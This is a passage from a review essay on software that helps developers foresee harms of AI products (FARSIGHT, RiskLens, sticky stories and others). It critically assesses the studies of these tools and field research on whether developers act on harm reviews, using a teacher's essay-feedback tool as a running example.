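| Application domain | 1.058 | Match | Match |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | | |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | Match | |
| Output type | 0.762 | Match | |
| Target user group | 0.650 | | Match |
| Model class | 0.632 | Match | |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | Match | |
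| Points from features | | 4.978 | 1.708 |

Similar wording can add or subtract at most 0.503 points, so the cheating report would easily outrank the exam algorithm. But the exam algorithm is arguably the better warning for a teacher, because in both that case and Rosa's, a machine takes over part of a teacher's or examiner's judgement. None of the eight features records this, so matching on features would not necessarily have helped Rosa.

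Tang and colleagues later added 13 features that participants in their user study had asked for, including the groups at risk, the type of harm and the way the system failed. These features could bring the exam algorithm closer, but a new product has not failed yet, so GPT-4o has to predict how it might. RiskLens then favours incidents that resemble the predicted failure, which helps little with failures GPT-4o did not predict.

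RiskLens seems to choose better incidents than plain text similarity does. GPT-4o compared the two methods' choices for 50 products, without being told which method had made each choice, and preferred RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 per cent). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while text similarity found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. Text similarity sometimes did better. For a business intelligence product, it found a case in which an insurer used AI to deny patients care, which GPT-4o judged closer to the product's time-critical decisions than RiskLens's case about chat data.

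GPT-4o, the judge, had also assigned the features and written the training labels, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce output that GPT-4o rates highly. The best evidence against this is that one of the authors, rating 50 comparisons, agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.71). The win rate rose to 91.4 per cent with the 13 extra features, but the researchers had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect the same concerns, so the two rates aren't comparable. Tang and colleagues didn't test RiskLens against FARSIGHT itself.

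### Stories meant to stick

Some developers see a list of harms and conclude that none of it concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents software for these developers (RAI stands for responsible AI). The software produces "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the developer's own system. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. David is the only employee who needs the accessible lift, so the system treats it as little used and postpones its maintenance. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours.

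The stories should have five qualities, which Nahar and colleagues adapted from a book on memorable communication, *Made to Stick*. They should be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant to the developer's work, and diverse in the people and harms they cover. A single instruction to a language model tended to produce familiar stories about race and gender, so the researchers divided the work into eight steps. The developer first describes the system, its purpose and a typical user, which keeps the stories relevant. The software then proceeds as follows:

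1. Start from a fixed list of harm types, such as cultural misrepresentation and unequal access to opportunities.
2. List direct and indirect stakeholders, including surprising ones.
3. Give each stakeholder possible characteristics, such as age or ethnicity.
4. Write a story for every combination of harm type and stakeholder.
5. Write new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid.
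6. Sort the stories into ten groups by the similarity of their embeddings, and pick from the five smallest groups.
7. Revise the stories up to three times, until a second model finds them concrete and severe enough.
8. Choose the two stories with the greatest harm.

Step 6 uses embeddings to find stories that have little in common with the rest, whereas FARSIGHT uses them to find reports that resemble the prompt. Step 6 can therefore surface a harm that has no precedent. For the essay tool, one such story might be about a deaf pupil whose first language is sign language. The tool corrects her grammar so often that the school moves her to a remedial class, where she misses the course she needs for university.

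In a test on 15 applications, 99 per cent of the sticky stories counted as severe and 78 per cent as surprising, compared with 68 and 35 per cent of stories from a single instruction. But the software selects for severity and surprise, and no step estimates how likely a story is. Surprising harms are often surprising because they are rare, so the selection probably favours unlikely events. That is acceptable if the aim is to make a sceptical developer think, but two sticky stories are a poor basis for deciding which harms to fix first. The list of harm types is also mostly about fairness between groups, so a story in which every pupil loses the same skill is unlikely to emerge. Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose a few powerful stories over a complete list.

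### Simulated communities

All the software discussed so far describes harms in words. *Social Simulacra* (Park and colleagues, 2022) instead shows designers a simulated community before real people join. A designer who plans an online forum describes its purpose, its rules and a few typical members. A language model invents many more members and writes their posts and replies, including hostile ones. The designer can then change a rule, generate the conversations again and see what is different. Buçinca and colleagues cite this work as a way to help designers refine a community's rules.

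This can reveal problems that come from people's reactions to one another. Suppose the teacher wants pupils to post their AI comments on a class page and discuss them. A list of harms might include "embarrassment", but a simulated page could show pupils comparing how many corrections they each got, or ganging up on the one with the most. She could then try a rule that only the writer sees the corrections.

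Even a plausible conversation doesn't forecast what real pupils will do, because the simulated pupils behave as the model's training data suggests, which may not be how thirteen-year-olds at her school behave. The simulated pupils also have no friendships or reputations outside the simulation and, like ImpactBench's simulated users, can't show dependence. The essay tool as it stands has no community around it, so there is nothing to simulate.

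### What each tool can find

| Tool | What the user provides | What it is good at finding | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A description of the application and its possible errors | How the same error affects different people | Harm from misuse or from a system that works well |
| BLIP | A subject to browse | Documented harms outside the user's usual concerns | Harms that technology magazines don't cover |
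| FARSIGHT | The prompt itself | Unforeseen uses and indirect stakeholders, plus news reports on the same subject | In its alert, new or diffuse harms and anything the prompt doesn't mention |
| RiskLens | A product description | Past failures of systems with similar features | Failures of a kind the model doesn't expect |
| Sticky-story generator | A description of the system, its purpose and a typical user | Severe, surprising harms to people whom developers overlook | Ordinary harms, and harms that affect everyone equally |
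| Social Simulacra | A community's purpose, rules and typical members | Conflict and abuse between members | Slow changes in people, and effects outside the community |

The differences between these tools affect which harms on the teacher's own worksheet they are likely to find. The easiest to find is pupils getting the feedback tool to rewrite their work. Newspapers have written about cheating for years, so both FARSIGHT and RiskLens would probably bring up a report. AHA! might find the harm to a pupil who gets corrections instead of questions about her argument, if somebody lists her as a stakeholder. A child's cry for help going unread is harder to find, because it can happen without any error by the feedback tool when the teacher has stopped reading the essays. FARSIGHT's tree could still suggest this harm if the user adds a use case in which teachers send comments without looking at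 the essays.

The drift of the whole writing course is the hardest harm to find with any of these tools. A language model can write the sentence "schools may come to teach what the tool comments on", and FARSIGHT's tree may produce something like it for an indirect stakeholder such as future pupils. But none of the tools works out how the drift would happen or how fast, and no past report supports it. The suggestion would appear as one line among 30 and would be easy to delete as far-fetched.

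Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after people have thought about harms themselves. That seems sensible for the other tools too, because the teacher knows things about her pupils that no prompt or product description contains. She can also do the second check without special software, by asking any chatbot for possible uses of her tool, then for the people each use would affect, then for the harms to each of them, and correcting each answer before going on. The list of uses deserves the most care, because if a use is missing, the people it affects and the harms to them will be missing from the later answers too.

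## Controlled studies of harm-aware prototyping

Software that lists possible harms is useful only if it helps people foresee harms they would otherwise have missed, and researchers seldom test whether it does. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications on 27 responsible-AI tools, including workshop guides, documentation templates and software that checks models for bias. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, or how easily people can use a tool. Berman and colleagues distinguish usability from efficacy, whether a tool can produce the intended result under ideal conditions, and from effectiveness, whether it does so in ordinary work. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness.

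The typical evaluation was small, with one person at a time trying the tool, often on a public dataset about loans or reoffending. An engineer might find it easy to document a dataset in such a session but then fail to get her manager's permission to spend working hours on it. Ease of use can even conflict with a tool's purpose, since many of these tools are meant to interrupt how people usually work. The figure of four in 37 doesn't describe the whole field, because the search ended in December 2022 and the reviewers picked the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates.

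The studies of FARSIGHT, sticky stories and RiskLens are newer and measure more than ease of use. But in all three, people used the software in sessions that researchers arranged, so the results are mostly about efficacy.

### The FARSIGHT experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees who had written prompts before. Half were software engineers, nine were product managers, and the rest included linguists and AI researchers. On average, they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Madaio, one of the three reviewers, also worked on FARSIGHT. The experiment has several of the features the reviewers criticise: participants worked alone, in a test session, and all came from the researchers' own company.

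The experiment compared three aids: the full version of FARSIGHT; FARSIGHT Lite, which had the alert symbol and the sidebar but not the editable tree; and the Envisioning Guide, a shared document that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling steps with Shelby and colleagues' types of harm. In each of three or four tasks, participants read a prompt and wrote down who the application might harm and how.

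| Task | Application | Help available | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool that shortens and improves emails | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | A classifier that detects toxic text | FARSIGHT, FARSIGHT Lite or the guide | 25 minutes |
| 3 | A tool that summarises articles | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people only) | A maths tutor | A different aid from task 2 | 25 minutes |

The study had six conditions with seven people in each. In task 2, two conditions used FARSIGHT, two used FARSIGHT Lite and two used the guide, so each aid had 14 users. Everyone who started with the guide used one of the two versions of FARSIGHT in task 4. Half of those who started with each version of FARSIGHT used the guide in task 4, and the other half stopped after task 3. Assignment was random, except that it took account of whether people had 60 or 90 minutes.

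The main result is the change between tasks 1 and 3, which participants did without help. On average, people who used FARSIGHT in between listed 2.42 more harms in task 3, people who used FARSIGHT Lite listed 3.00 more, and people who used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Other people later rated the likelihood and severity of the harms, and the average ratings did not change significantly in any group.

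Participants also listed about four more harms while using either version of FARSIGHT than while using the guide. This difference is less impressive because FARSIGHT's users could pick harms that a language model had written, whereas the guide's users had to write their own. Although the researchers counted only the harms that participants agreed with and would report to colleagues, people can approve a suggested harm much faster than they can think of one.

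### From failures to people

In the recordings, most participants started from ways the system could fail, such as a wrong summary, an invented fact or leaked data. After using any of the three aids, more of them started by asking who would use the application and for what. FARSIGHT had the largest effect and the guide the smallest. One participant described their earlier approach as "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective" and said they were thinking more about the product's users by the third task. Another had begun by trying to protect the AI company.

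FARSIGHT was also the most effective at getting people to consider indirect stakeholders and what Wang and colleagues call cascading harms. These are harms that follow from other harms, or that occur even though the application works as intended. For example, FARSIGHT listed unfair rejection of job applicants as a possible harm of the toxicity classifier, and one participant added that a company's efforts to hire more diverse staff would then suffer. Societal harm often arises in this way, so getting people to consider such effects helps more in assessing it than listing two or three additional harms.

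FARSIGHT Lite did less than the guide to get participants to think about indirect stakeholders, probably because it shows only one direct stakeholder for each use. But more people in the Lite group had thought of indirect stakeholders from the start, which left less room for improvement. With 14 people per group, small differences like this could easily be due to chance.

When the software suggested that pupils without the maths tutor might feel left behind, some participants thought this was a crucial point. Others objected to counting harm to people who don't use the application. Someone who holds that view will delete many societal harms from the list, however good the suggestions are.

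Some participants also found the exercise upsetting, because FARSIGHT showed them what could go wrong but not how to prevent it. One said it was "adding anxiety" without giving them anything to do. Several others thought of precautions unprompted, such as letting people appeal when the classifier removes their posts. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's application became safer.

### What a comparison with zero leaves open

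Wang and colleagues tested each group separately for whether its average change differed from zero. Such a test can't separate the effect of an aid from anything else that changed between tasks 1 and 3. By task 3, all participants had practised twice, and the application had changed, for everyone, from emails to articles. People may think of more harms for an article summariser because readers, writers and newspapers all have a stake in it.

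The guide group is a useful comparison because its members had the same practice and the same two applications, yet listed no more harms than before. However, a significant rise in one group and no significant change in another do not show that the groups differ significantly, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference for the unaided tasks. Such a test would probably have found a significant difference in FARSIGHT's favor. The published p-values imply that each of the two FARSIGHT averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of roughly 0.6 harms, and the gaps between those averages and the guide group's were about 2.6 and 3.1 harms.

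The gap is harder to interpret because three people listed far fewer harms after using the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect that reading it had tired them. If so, FARSIGHT's advantage is partly due to fatigue from reading the guide. Another group that spent the 25 minutes on unrelated work would have shown how much people improve, or tire, without any aid.

The paper also describes the full version of FARSIGHT as more effective than FARSIGHT Lite "across all measures" and cites this as support for giving users more control. On the unaided count, however, the full version scored lower than Lite, 2.42 against 3.00. The difference of 0.58 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.85, so the counts give no good reason to prefer either version. The case for the tree rests on the shift towards indirect stakeholders and cascading harms, and on the fact that participants liked it.

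Another weakness is that task 3 came straight after task 2, when participants still had FARSIGHT's sequence of uses, stakeholders and harms fresh in their minds. One participant promised to use that sequence in future, but the researchers did not follow up later. They acknowledge this limitation, and that people outside the technology industry might respond differently. A teacher, for example, would probably need less prompting to think about pupils and more help understanding how a model can fail.

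### Seven raters and 989 harms

Finding more harms is useful only if they are worth knowing about, so Wang and colleagues had seven people rate the 989 harms from the four tasks, of which 895 were distinct. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, three were other researchers in industry, and all had experience with responsible AI. Three raters, chosen at random for each harm, scored its likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 without being told which aid the participant had used.

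The raters hardly agreed. Average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity (a caption in the appendix gives 0.11 and 0.10). For severity, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from −0.23, which is worse than chance, to 0.31.

One participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations. The three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. The analysis used the averages, both 2.67. One rater strongly doubted that the harm would happen and another was confident that it would, but the averages alone make it look like a moderate harm.

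Raters also disagreed about harms familiar to teachers. They gave likelihood scores of 4, 1 and 3 to an entry about students who use the maths tutor to cheat and so lose opportunities to learn. They gave 4, 3 and 3 to a second entry with the same meaning but slightly different wording.

Kappa may somewhat understate how well the raters agreed. In the paper's printed sample of ratings, 3 is by far the most common score, and kappa can be low when nearly all scores are the same, even if raters often match. But ratings that hardly vary can't distinguish good suggestions from poor ones.

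Averaging three raters helps, though not enough. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Taking kappa as a rough value for r, three raters give (3 × 0.14) / (1 + 2 × 0.14) = 0.33 for likelihood, and 0.23 for severity. So only about a third of the variation in the harms' likelihood scores, and a quarter in their severity scores, reflects what the raters had in common, and the rest is individual opinion or noise.

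This undermines the paper's conclusion that participants found more harms while the quality of those harms "remains consistent". Random noise in the ratings would not favour one aid over another, but it can hide a real difference. Participants might have listed better harms after using FARSIGHT, or padded their lists with weak ones, and ratings like these could easily have missed either change. To show that quality stayed the same, the researchers would have needed to say how large a drop would matter and then rule out a drop of that size. The likelihood and severity ratings also don't measure whether the team would have thought of a harm anyway.

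Hiding the labels may not have fully blinded the raters in the tasks where people had help. Many of the harms exported from FARSIGHT begin in the same way, for instance "HR departments use it to screen job applicants", and raters who had built the software could probably recognise them. The unaided tasks don't have this problem.

Wang and colleagues describe the ratings as an initial step. They attribute the disagreement to the raters' different backgrounds and doubt that more or better raters would remove it. They may be right about severity, but the question about likelihood was vague. Raters had to say whether a harm "is likely to occur for this stakeholder" without knowing how many people would use the application or for how long. A bad summary will almost certainly embarrass some journalist somewhere, but it is unlikely to embarrass any particular journalist this year. The raters would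 probably have agreed more if they had been asked whether the harm would affect at least one user in a hundred within a year.

The number of harms is also an unreliable measure, because the researchers asked people to list as many as possible and anyone can lengthen a list by splitting one harm into three. Several of the published entries, for example, are variations on students cheating. For this reason, Nahar and colleagues, who developed the sticky stories, do not find the number of harms very meaningful and mainly counted how many different kinds of harm people identified.

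### Sticky stories and reluctant developers

Developers who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it already. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach those who don't, so they advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning models and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Five of the 29 practitioners they recruited still turned out to be enthusiasts.

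Each participant filled in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment for a project of their own. One part asked about unequal access to resources and opportunities, and the other about outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups. Everyone did one part without stories and then the other with two stories about their own system, with the topics in random order. One group got sticky stories, which the software had made severe, concrete and surprising. The other group got ordinary stories of similar length, which GPT-4o had written from a single instruction. Judging by the published averages, the sticky group had 16 people and the other had 13.

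| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, then the second | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task, then the second | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in the first task, then new ones in the second | 1.23, then 0.31 | 0.81, then 1.38 |
| Subcategories in the first task, then new ones in the second | 1.38, then 0.54 | 1.06, then 1.88 |

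The task without stories always came first, so the study can't show how much any story helps compared with none. People may improve with practice or get tired, as Nahar and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between the two kinds of story is sounder because both groups did the tasks in the same order. People who read the ordinary stories, which are roughly what a developer would get by asking a chatbot for examples of harm, listed no more harms than before. Asking the chatbot a more careful series of questions might work better.

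The additional time is hard to interpret. Participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes working through five stories. The researchers also point out that time can reflect confusion. In the recordings, however, people with ordinary stories mostly skimmed them, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste a scenario into the form. People with sticky stories more often stopped to compare the story with their own system.

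The sticky group found about 4.5 times as many new categories as the other group. This ratio, apparently the strongest result, exaggerates the difference, because the sticky group had found fewer categories in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, its members identified 2.19 categories on average, compared with 1.54 in the other group, which is about 40 per cent more, or less than one extra category per person. The statistical analysis adjusted for the first task and still found a clear effect, so the stories probably did broaden people's thinking.

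The treatment also overlaps somewhat with the test. The software starts from a fixed list of harm types, drawn partly from the same taxonomy the researchers later used to sort participants' answers. A developer who reads a story about cultural misrepresentation and then enters cultural misrepresentation on the form is credited with a new category. This is a real gain if the harm applies to the system, but it doesn't show that the developer could find another category without help. FARSIGHT's third task was a better test of that because participants did it unaided.

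Some individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. One participant had dismissed stereotyping as irrelevant to the system, then read a story, realized that stereotyping could affect their wife's country, and added related harms. Of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 were in the sticky group. This is encouraging but not unexpected, because that group's stories were selected for being surprising. The five enthusiasts listed about the same harms whichever stories they read, which fits the idea that the stories mainly help people who wouldn't otherwise make an effort, though five people are too few to be sure.

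The researchers later wrote to the 25 participants who had reached the two-month mark, and nine replied. All six from the sticky group described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three from the other group had done little or nothing, although one had shared what they learned with a responsible-AI team. These replies are self-reported, and people who had changed something were probably more willing to answer. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion from them.

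### Do dramatic stories distort judgements of likelihood?

A story that makes a harm memorable may also make it seem more likely than it is. Nahar and colleagues justify choosing severe stories by citing research on the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by how strongly its outcome makes us feel. The same tendency could lead a developer to spend a month preventing a vivid accident and ignore a less dramatic problem that affects users every day. With the essay tool, a teacher who has read about a deaf pupil wrongly moved to a remedial class might worry about that and forget that most of her pupils are getting less practice in argument.

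The study did not measure how likely participants thought any harm was, so it can't settle this. Their comments while reading suggest that they were not simply credulous. One participant, who worked on software that writes code, called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then recognised the more ordinary problem that such software may work less well on code written by people who don't use English. Another found a story "a little far-fetched" but connected it to personal experience of harassment. In both cases an unlikely story led to a more plausible concern, which is how the stories are meant to work.

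However, people can reject a story's details and still come away with an inflated sense of the danger. Researchers could test for this by asking both groups how often certain harms occur, including some whose frequency is known. If readers of sticky stories overestimated the known frequencies by more than the other group did, the stories would be distorting their judgement. Until someone runs this test, it seems sensible to use such stories to collect possible harms, and to use whatever data exist to judge how likely those harms are.

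### RiskLens and a judge that wrote the answers

The main evaluation of RiskLens used GPT-4o as the judge and involved no users. GPT-4o chose RiskLens's incidents over those found by text similarity in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, and in 91.4 per cent after Tang and colleagues added 13 features and revised the judging criteria. It also chose the original version's top choice for 128 of 150 products (85.3 per cent) added after that version's training data ended in October 2024.

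Because GPT-4o also assigned the features and wrote the training labels, its biases could affect the result. If it overrates incidents from the same industry, for example, RiskLens would learn to choose such incidents, and GPT-4o would score those choices highly. Text similarity was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. Testing on newer products shows that RiskLens still agrees with GPT-4o about products it hasn't seen, but doesn't show that GPT-4o's judgments are correct.

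The only check against human judgement is the sample of 50 comparisons in which one author agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o preferred RiskLens about as often in this sample as it did overall, the author preferred it in at least 72 per cent of cases, even if GPT-4o had chosen RiskLens in every case where they disagreed. RiskLens therefore probably chooses better incidents than text similarity, at least in its makers' opinion. The test would be more convincing if product developers from outside the project compared the two without knowing which was which.

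Whether the new features helped is less clear, because the judging criteria changed at the same time. Comparing the old and new versions by the same criteria would have settled this. Tang and colleagues did find that the new version predicted relevance labels much less accurately without the added features, with the average squared error rising from 0.0190 to 0.0324. But a model also made these labels, so a lower error means closer agreement with a model.

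In a separate study, 21 graduate students and researchers who knew AI well used RiskLens, each spending up to two hours on one product. They drew a diagram of how they would assess the product's risks, explored the incidents and scenarios in RiskLens, and then revised the diagram if they thought their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity, completeness and rigour.

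This is weak evidence that RiskLens improved anything, because the study had no comparison group, only the participants rated the plans, and they knew which plan was the revised one. Most people would probably rate a plan higher after working on it for another hour, with or without software. Tang and colleagues say they can't attribute the changes to RiskLens alone.

The participants' comments are more informative. One had started from "a gut feeling" and later used the incident reports to justify the ratings, which made the decision "feel more defensible". Having reasons is an improvement if colleagues can examine them, but these reasons came from a database built largely on press coverage, so a rating can become easier to defend without becoming more accurate. Finding more risks also seems to have been easier than deciding which ones mattered, since participants rated the improvement in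 the breadth of risks they considered at 4.24 out of 5, and the improvement in their methods of prioritising risks at only 3.52.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Buçinca and colleagues evaluated AHA! by analysing the harms it produced and, as Wang and colleagues mention, by interviewing responsible-AI researchers. These researchers can tell whether a suggested harm makes sense, but they already think about harm in their work, so their opinion is a poor guide to whether AHA! would help someone who doesn't. The accuracy checks on BLIP's summaries likewise measure the quality of its material, not what readers do with it. According to Nahar and colleagues, earlier studies of tools like these did not control for participants' motivation, so the benefits may be smaller for people who don't want to use them.

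These evaluations don't allow a fair ranking of the tools. FARSIGHT was compared with a long document, sticky stories with plainer stories, and RiskLens with a simple search method. The evaluations also measured different outcomes, namely unaided lists of harms, new categories on a form, and a language model's preferences. FARSIGHT's gain of 2.42 harms therefore can't be compared directly with the sticky stories' gain of about one new category.

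A better comparison would test several tools with similar people working on the same applications, and include one group that uses an ordinary chatbot and one that gets only the same amount of time to think. Before anyone starts, the researchers could ask teachers, pupils and parents to list possible harms of an application such as the essay tool, then count how many each participant finds. This would still test participants against other people's predictions, but it would reward finding a harm that matters to somebody over rewording one already on the list. Repeating the task a month later without the software would show whether people had learned anything lasting.

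Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing from education research, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence for teaching methods by common standards. They admit that the analogy is imperfect. As with AI tutors, the software can change during a trial, and so can the work of the teams that use it. The people who build such tools also often have little money to evaluate them. For an early prototype, a small study is enough to show whether the idea is promising. A company that wants to make thousands of developers use one of these tools could afford a larger trial. It could introduce the software to randomly chosen teams first, and record which features the teams changed or dropped and which problems users later reported.

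## Field studies: whether developers use these methods and act on them

Unlike participants in an experiment, developers at work usually don't have an hour set aside to think about harm or a researcher interested in what they write, and they have a release date to meet. Researchers have observed, interviewed and surveyed developers to find out whether they use harm-aware methods under these conditions and whether they change anything as a result.

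### The templates at one company

Before Nahar and colleagues designed their sticky stories, they spent much of 2023 observing a technology company that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. They sat in on eight project meetings, three meetings of the governance team running this effort, and four working sessions between a member of that team and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists, and spoke informally with developers. This came to about 22 hours and more than 50 pages of notes.

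The governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, run training and coached people individually. The researchers had come to improve these materials, but found that developers largely ignored them. One data scientist filling in a template about her system's design completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if the company required it. Another team filled in its templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. Templates completed that late can no longer affect the design, though they may look the same as ones completed early.

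When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". They conjecture that news coverage is partly to blame. Someone who has mostly read about bias by race and gender may conclude that a project involving neither is safe, and overlook privacy or physical safety. The data scientist may also have known that a longer answer would lead to more work.

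The study covered one company, and the researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, so they could have missed conversations about harm at people's desks. They also had to rely on notes because they were not allowed to record. But the company had brought them in to support the governance team, and developers probably knew this. People in that position usually try to look more interested than they are, which makes the developers' indifference more convincing.

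### What developers and designers report

Developers with expertise in responsible AI may be more likely to consider harm. Of the ten Google prototypers whom Wang and colleagues first interviewed, three of the four with this expertise usually considered harm while writing prompts, compared with none of the other six. Such a small sample can't show whether training creates the habit or people who already have it seek out training.

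A larger study, *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (Namer and Joines, 2025), surveyed designers of digital products in general, not only AI. It covered designers in the United States who had at least three years' experience and worked in-house on products for customers. Namer and Joines recruited participants through professional mailing lists, Slack groups, LinkedIn and Reddit in May and June 2023, and did not pay them. Of the 186 people who responded, 118 met the criteria and 96 finished the survey.

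| Question | Main answers, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Which type of harm matters most in your work? | Privacy: 35 |
| How confident are you in identifying potential harm? | Confident: 39; unconfident: 20 |
| How easy is it for designers to consider harm? | Not easy: 45 |
| How often do ethics and harm come up in team discussions? | Never or occasionally: 50; daily: 4 |
| What are the biggest barriers? (several answers allowed) | Conflicting priorities: 65; lack of time or resources: 61; lack of knowledge or training: 57; resistance from stakeholders: 52; company or team culture: 42 |
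| What would help? (several answers allowed) | Tools or checklists: 70; guidelines or codes: 65; training: 53; metrics: 49; ethical theory: 42 |

In this survey, "stakeholders" mostly means the managers and clients who set priorities, not the people a product affects.

Designers who don't care about harm were unlikely to volunteer for an unpaid survey about it, so the subject probably comes up even less often in the average team. The confidence figures mean little, because nobody tested whether confident designers were better at finding harms, and extreme confidence was most common among the least experienced. Namer and Joines also defined harm as something an individual experiences. Their survey listed "societal harm" as one type, with fake news and propaganda as examples, but it reveals little about whether designers think about slow damage to institutions.

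The demand for checklists is odd, because many already exist. Namer and Joines cite a review that found 63 ethical design methods, nearly half of them published in paywalled academic journals that many designers can't access. Better access would help some people, but the company that Nahar and colleagues observed had free templates and staff to explain them, and its developers still avoided the templates. Designers may want a checklist and still not use it when they have a deadline.

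Organisations may not assess risks to people's rights carefully even when their AI can affect a benefits claim or an asylum application. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on 38 interviews about such systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviewees were providers, who develop or sell the systems, deployers, who use them, and outside experts. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Nobody who worked on AI in education mentioned the right to education. One organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries said one of the "unspoken premises" was that the system did not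 compromise the right to asylum.

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act applied, and several interviewees were waiting for official guidance. Informal checks can also be serious. One provider of an employment system held quarterly meetings to question the assumptions behind its tests, though it didn't call this risk management. Still, it is hard for others to challenge assumptions that nobody has written down.

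Better templates may not help if the people filling them in have different ideas of what harm is. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) proposes a study of how personal experience, employers and the media shape those ideas. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez noticed that some practitioners worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias or overreliance, much as opposing camps in the press do. She plans an online survey and 45-to-60-minute interviews with people who work on AI products, especially those who design safety tests. The media's influence is plausible, but neither she nor Nahar and colleagues have tested it, and her study has no sample or findings yet.

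### Why a known harm can stay in a product

Finding a harm doesn't necessarily change anything. FRA interviewed one organisation that used AI in employment and had measured whether its system was biased by gender or age. This raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies.

The person who finds a harm often lacks the authority to act on it. The teacher who wrote the essay-feedback prompt can delete it, but a designer at a large company usually has to persuade a manager. One of Namer and Joines' respondents called getting stakeholders to support such work "a big barrier". Another said revenue usually comes first and schedules leave no time for considering harm. The two problems reinforce each other, because a designer who could delay the release would have less need to persuade anyone.

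Raising a concern can also be unpleasant. One designer described weighing the consequences of letting a problem go against "the personal cost of speaking up", and said that the burden of spotting harm falls disproportionately on women and underrepresented groups. Only three respondents discussed a lack of diversity, so the survey can't show how common this is. But the designer's account suggests that a team may know about more harms than it documents. The anxiety some FARSIGHT users felt was different, because it came from not knowing what to do next.

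Many developers don't know which precautions work. FRA found few examples of proven measures that organisations could copy, and most of the measures they used addressed privacy or bias. Organisations relied heavily on human oversight, in which a person checks the system's output. This is weaker than it sounds, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right. If the essay tool's first 200 comments are sensible, the teacher will probably read the next one less carefully.

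Warnings also lose their effect when repeated. A teacher who tries 20 slightly different versions of her prompt in an afternoon might see almost the same FARSIGHT symbol 20 times. The symbol doesn't interrupt her, which should help, but Wang and colleagues' experiment was too short to show whether people still look at it after a month.

### Fixes, owners and gates

The simplest response is to attach a possible fix to each warning. For the harm "pupils still learning English get fewer questions about their arguments", the software could suggest adding a line to the prompt that asks for one such question in every set of comments. Wang and colleagues list extra prompt instructions, output filters and monitoring among the known ways to reduce harm from language models, but FARSIGHT doesn't recommend any of them. A suggested fix can give false comfort, so the teacher should run her old essays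 through the prompt again to see whether the new line makes a difference.

Somebody also has to be responsible for each harm on the list. In Wang and colleagues' first study, participants rated a feature for exporting and sharing harms at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.3 for the alert symbol. Only ten people took part, and they were reacting to sketches and early designs, but the result is consistent with the idea that prototypers want to report harms to someone who can deal with them. A named owner could decide by a set date whether to fix the problem, accept it or drop the feature. This only works if the owner has the authority to spend money or delay the release, and isn't just there to take the blame.

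A release gate goes further by blocking launch until someone has approved the product's harm review. Some companies already have such gates, but Nahar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether developers who face them think harder or do the minimum needed to pass. The developer who would use a template only under orders would presumably fill it in at a gate, but perhaps no more carefully than the team that completed its templates for clients. Refusing approval just before launch is also expensive, because the company has already spent most of the money. Acting on a review of the prototype costs less, though the product needs a second check if the design changes later.

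Some companies have reportedly stopped projects early. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion, and before anyone had built the product, Google decided that the system could perpetuate biases such as those around race and gender. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and companies have little reason to publicise products they decided not to make. It also doesn't show that borrowers were better off, because the firm could have bought a similar system elsewhere.

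### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system, even if nobody in the organisation wants one. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 27* web page, lists six elements of the assessment. The table shows what a public school in the EU might write if it wanted the essay tool to suggest marks.

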